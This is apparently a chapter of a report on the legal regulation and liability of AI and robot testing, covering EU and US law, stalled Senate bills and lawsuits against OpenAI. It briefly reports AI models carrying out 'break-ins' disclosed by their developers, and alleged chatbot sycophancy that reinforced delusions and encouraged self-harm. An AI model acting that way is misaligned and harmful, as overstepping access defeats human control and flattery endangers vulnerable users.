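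Lawmakers acted early when they put these two categories on the list in 2023, before many companies sold humanoids, but the supporting detail is late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took AI in machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk rules and directed the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover subjects such as quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

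That leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without its detailed AI requirements, a gap that Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* also points out. A humanoid that goes on sale in Europe in 2027 would fall into this gap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full. The official guide to the regulation is also late, and IBF Solutions reports that it existed only as draft chapters. IBF Solutions also reports that a standard on protecting machines' control systems from tampering has been delayed, and that industry representatives have asked to postpone the related requirements to 11 December 2027.

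The same 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they did this because the standards and the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules were behind schedule.

Under the postponement, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that this exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Lawmakers meant to give certainty to companies already on the market, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even when a redesign would make the product safer.

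**General-purpose models.** The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer has to evaluate the model, reduce those risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which suggests the 20 working days of outside testing mentioned earlier, describes one way to do this. The Act required the code by 2 May 2025, but the final version appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers may rely on the code to show how they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they do, whereas following a harmonised standard would.

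Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to reach a particular test result. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that describes tests it never ran could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

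California has also begun to regulate AI testers. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), new state laws set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and another law requires outside child safety audits of companion chatbots.

### The Senate bill

A federal bill would have gone further. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. One objection is enough to stop a bill under this procedure (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected.

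The bill would create an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. Of the twelve outside tests listed in the previous section, only the one for GPT-4o lasted that long. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

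Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted independent judges to have a role. He also wants a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest IPOs in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord the same day.

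A separate draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also have overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the two parties' negotiations had stalled by the end of September.

The pacing problem does not fully explain this delay. The senators had legislative text, and the hazard was known because AI companies had just disclosed break-ins by their own models. The senators disagreed about who should hold the power and whether the states should keep their own. The same was true of New York's ban, which the legislature had already passed.

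### Liability for harm

An injured person does not have to wait for a new statute, because courts can apply old principles to new products. Suppose a robot arm restarts as soon as somebody closes its safety gate, and it crushes a worker who is still inside. In the United States, the worker could make three claims against the maker:

- **Defective design:** a reasonable alternative, such as a restart button outside the fence, would have prevented the injury.
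- **Failure to warn:** the manual did not say that closing the gate restarts the arm.
- **Negligence:** the maker did not take reasonable care, for example because it never considered that someone might be inside.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test for negligence. Leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the restart button costs $500 and lowers the chance of a serious injury over the robot's life from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. If the injury would cost $1 million, the button saves on average

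(0.002 − 0.0002) × $1,000,000 = $1,800

The maker should have fitted it. Courts seldom calculate this exactly, but they weigh the same factors. For an AI model, the hard part is estimating the probability.

American courts have not resolved whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but that was an early ruling and the parties later settled.

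The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The harm can be physical or a medically recognised psychological injury. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or free open-source software supplied outside a business.

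Two of its provisions matter especially for testing. Under the first, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes the product was defective if the company refuses. Under the second, the court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, injured people have fewer such rules to rely on before late 2027.

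Second, a company can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on what was discoverable, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance if it skipped a test. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) similarly advises machine makers that, until the new standards appear, they should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology.

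### Test records as evidence

Test records can help or hurt a company in court. Ford's crash tests of the Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, showed that its fuel tank could leak in a rear-end collision. Ford sold the car without fixing the problem, although the changes would have been cheap. After a 13-year-old passenger was severely burned in such a crash, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the judgment in 1981, relying partly on the crash tests as evidence that Ford knew about the danger. If Ford had moved or shielded the tank after the tests, the same records would have been evidence of care.

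The law limits how far a company can protect itself by not testing or not writing anything down. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Some companies have lawyers commission sensitive tests so that the resulting advice stays confidential, but this protects the communication with the lawyer, not the underlying facts. An American rule of evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, so a company has less reason to put off the repair.

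The most damaging record is usually a warning with no recorded response. If an engineer writes that a household robot grips too hard in 3 of 500 trials and the file ends there, a jury may infer that managers saw the result and did nothing. If the file also shows that the team lowered the grip force and repeated the trials, or why the team considered the remaining risk acceptable, the warning becomes evidence of a working process. Lau and colleagues mention a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that is accurate, a plaintiff's lawyers would want to see those warnings.

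AI developers publish some of this evidence themselves. Listing a limitation in a system card shows that the developer knew about it and was open about it. The listing is probably a weak warning, because few chatbot users read system cards.

### What a company has to prepare

For a start-up that plans to sell a household robot, legal preparation involves at least seven things:

| Item | What it contains | What can go wrong without it |
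|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Drawings, risk assessment, standards used, test reports | The maker cannot properly declare conformity or show its reasons |
| Foreseeable misuse | What children, guests and hurried owners might do | The engineers test only correct use |
| Warnings | The remaining risks, in the manual and on the robot | An owner can claim that nobody told them |
| Contracts | Who tests, who updates the software and who pays for a fault | The maker and its suppliers blame each other |
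| Insurance | Cover for injuries, recalls and legal costs | One accident could bankrupt the company |
| Incident plan | Who can stop the robots, who investigates and whom to notify | The company misses a legal deadline |
| Kept records | Software versions, logs, complaints and decisions | Nobody can reconstruct what the robot did |

The items depend on one another. A company should use its list of foreseeable misuse to change the design first and only then to write warnings, as machine designers do. EU law requires the maker to keep the technical file for ten years after the product goes on the market, and the engineers who wrote it may leave before then.

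Contracts between companies settle which of them pays in the end, but not whom an injured person can sue. If a start-up buys its robot's vision software, the contract can require the supplier to reimburse it for damages caused by a software fault. Under the EU directive, the injured owner can still claim from the start-up as the robot's maker, and no contract term can remove that right. The supplier's promise to reimburse the start-up is also worth little if the supplier goes bankrupt.

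The incident plan has to work quickly. In the United States, a company that learns of a possible substantial hazard in a consumer product generally has to tell the federal safety agency within 24 hours. A start-up may spend that time finding out which software version the robot was running. The plan should therefore specify who may suspend the whole fleet before the cause is known.

Insurance could make companies prepare earlier, because an insurer can ask for test results before any law requires them. But an insurer needs a history of losses to set a price, and new products have none. Some insurers respond by excluding the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources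 said the figure was much lower. A company without enough cover has to pay claims from its own funds, which gives a rich company a reason to be careful. The incentive is weaker for a start-up with little money, because it cannot lose more than it has.

Legal preparation often comes late because it requires the same people who are building the product. A risk assessment needs a settled design, and the engineers who could write it are still changing the design. Companies also have to pay for this work before the first sale, even though they may never be sued.

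The available surveys suggest many companies are unprepared, but these surveys are old and contain little about robot makers. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies use AI, classified 106 business AI systems under the draft AI Act. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. It is hard for a company to prepare for a rule when it can't tell whether the rule applies. In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 500 managers in Germany. About a quarter said their company was working intensively on the Act, and almost half said theirs had not seriously begun. Deloitte sells compliance advice, so it benefits from findings that companies are unprepared. Lawmakers have since postponed the deadlines, which gives these companies more time but also a reason to wait.

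### The suits against OpenAI

Claims about testing are now reaching the courts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, encouraged their son, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch the model a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies causing his death. It argued in court that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

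The allegation of a one-week test seems to conflict with the roughly ten weeks that OpenAI's outside red teamers had with GPT-4o. Both could be true if the red teamers worked on earlier versions and the final evaluations were short. A plaintiff's lawyers could check this in dated test logs, which they can ask a court to make the company hand over.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If so, the monitoring detected the messages, and the dispute is about how the company responded. A company with no monitoring would have no such record, but it would have to explain why it didn't monitor.

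On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it longer, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to hurt themselves or others. They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about these risks.

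OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It acknowledged that no system can be perfect, but said it would keep adding safeguards and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reports OpenAI's promise to keep improving protections for children. No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

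The states rely on consumer protection law, which mainly concerns whether a company deceived its customers. Deception is often easier to prove than a claim that a chatbot caused a particular death, and it makes a company's public statements about testing central to the case. A test report showing a serious problem would be strong evidence of deception if OpenAI had called ChatGPT safe, but if the tests were good and the company described them accurately, the report would be its best defence. States have used this approach before, winning $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI*. The article also reports dozens of private suits against OpenAI, as well as suits by Florida and the Canadian province of British Columbia.

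Some plaintiffs want limits on development as well as money. Xinhua reports that some of the states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. Such an order would work much like the 1938 drug law, since OpenAI would have to prove safety first. But it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge without a drug regulator's specialist staff would have to decide what counts as proof.

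Companies can also be sued for being cautious together. After Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026 and OpenAI's chief executive agreed, four paying subscribers filed a proposed class action. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The claim may fail, but the risk of being sued could discourage the kind of agreement that would help both firms in the two-company example. A law requiring longer tests would largely remove that risk, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with rivals.
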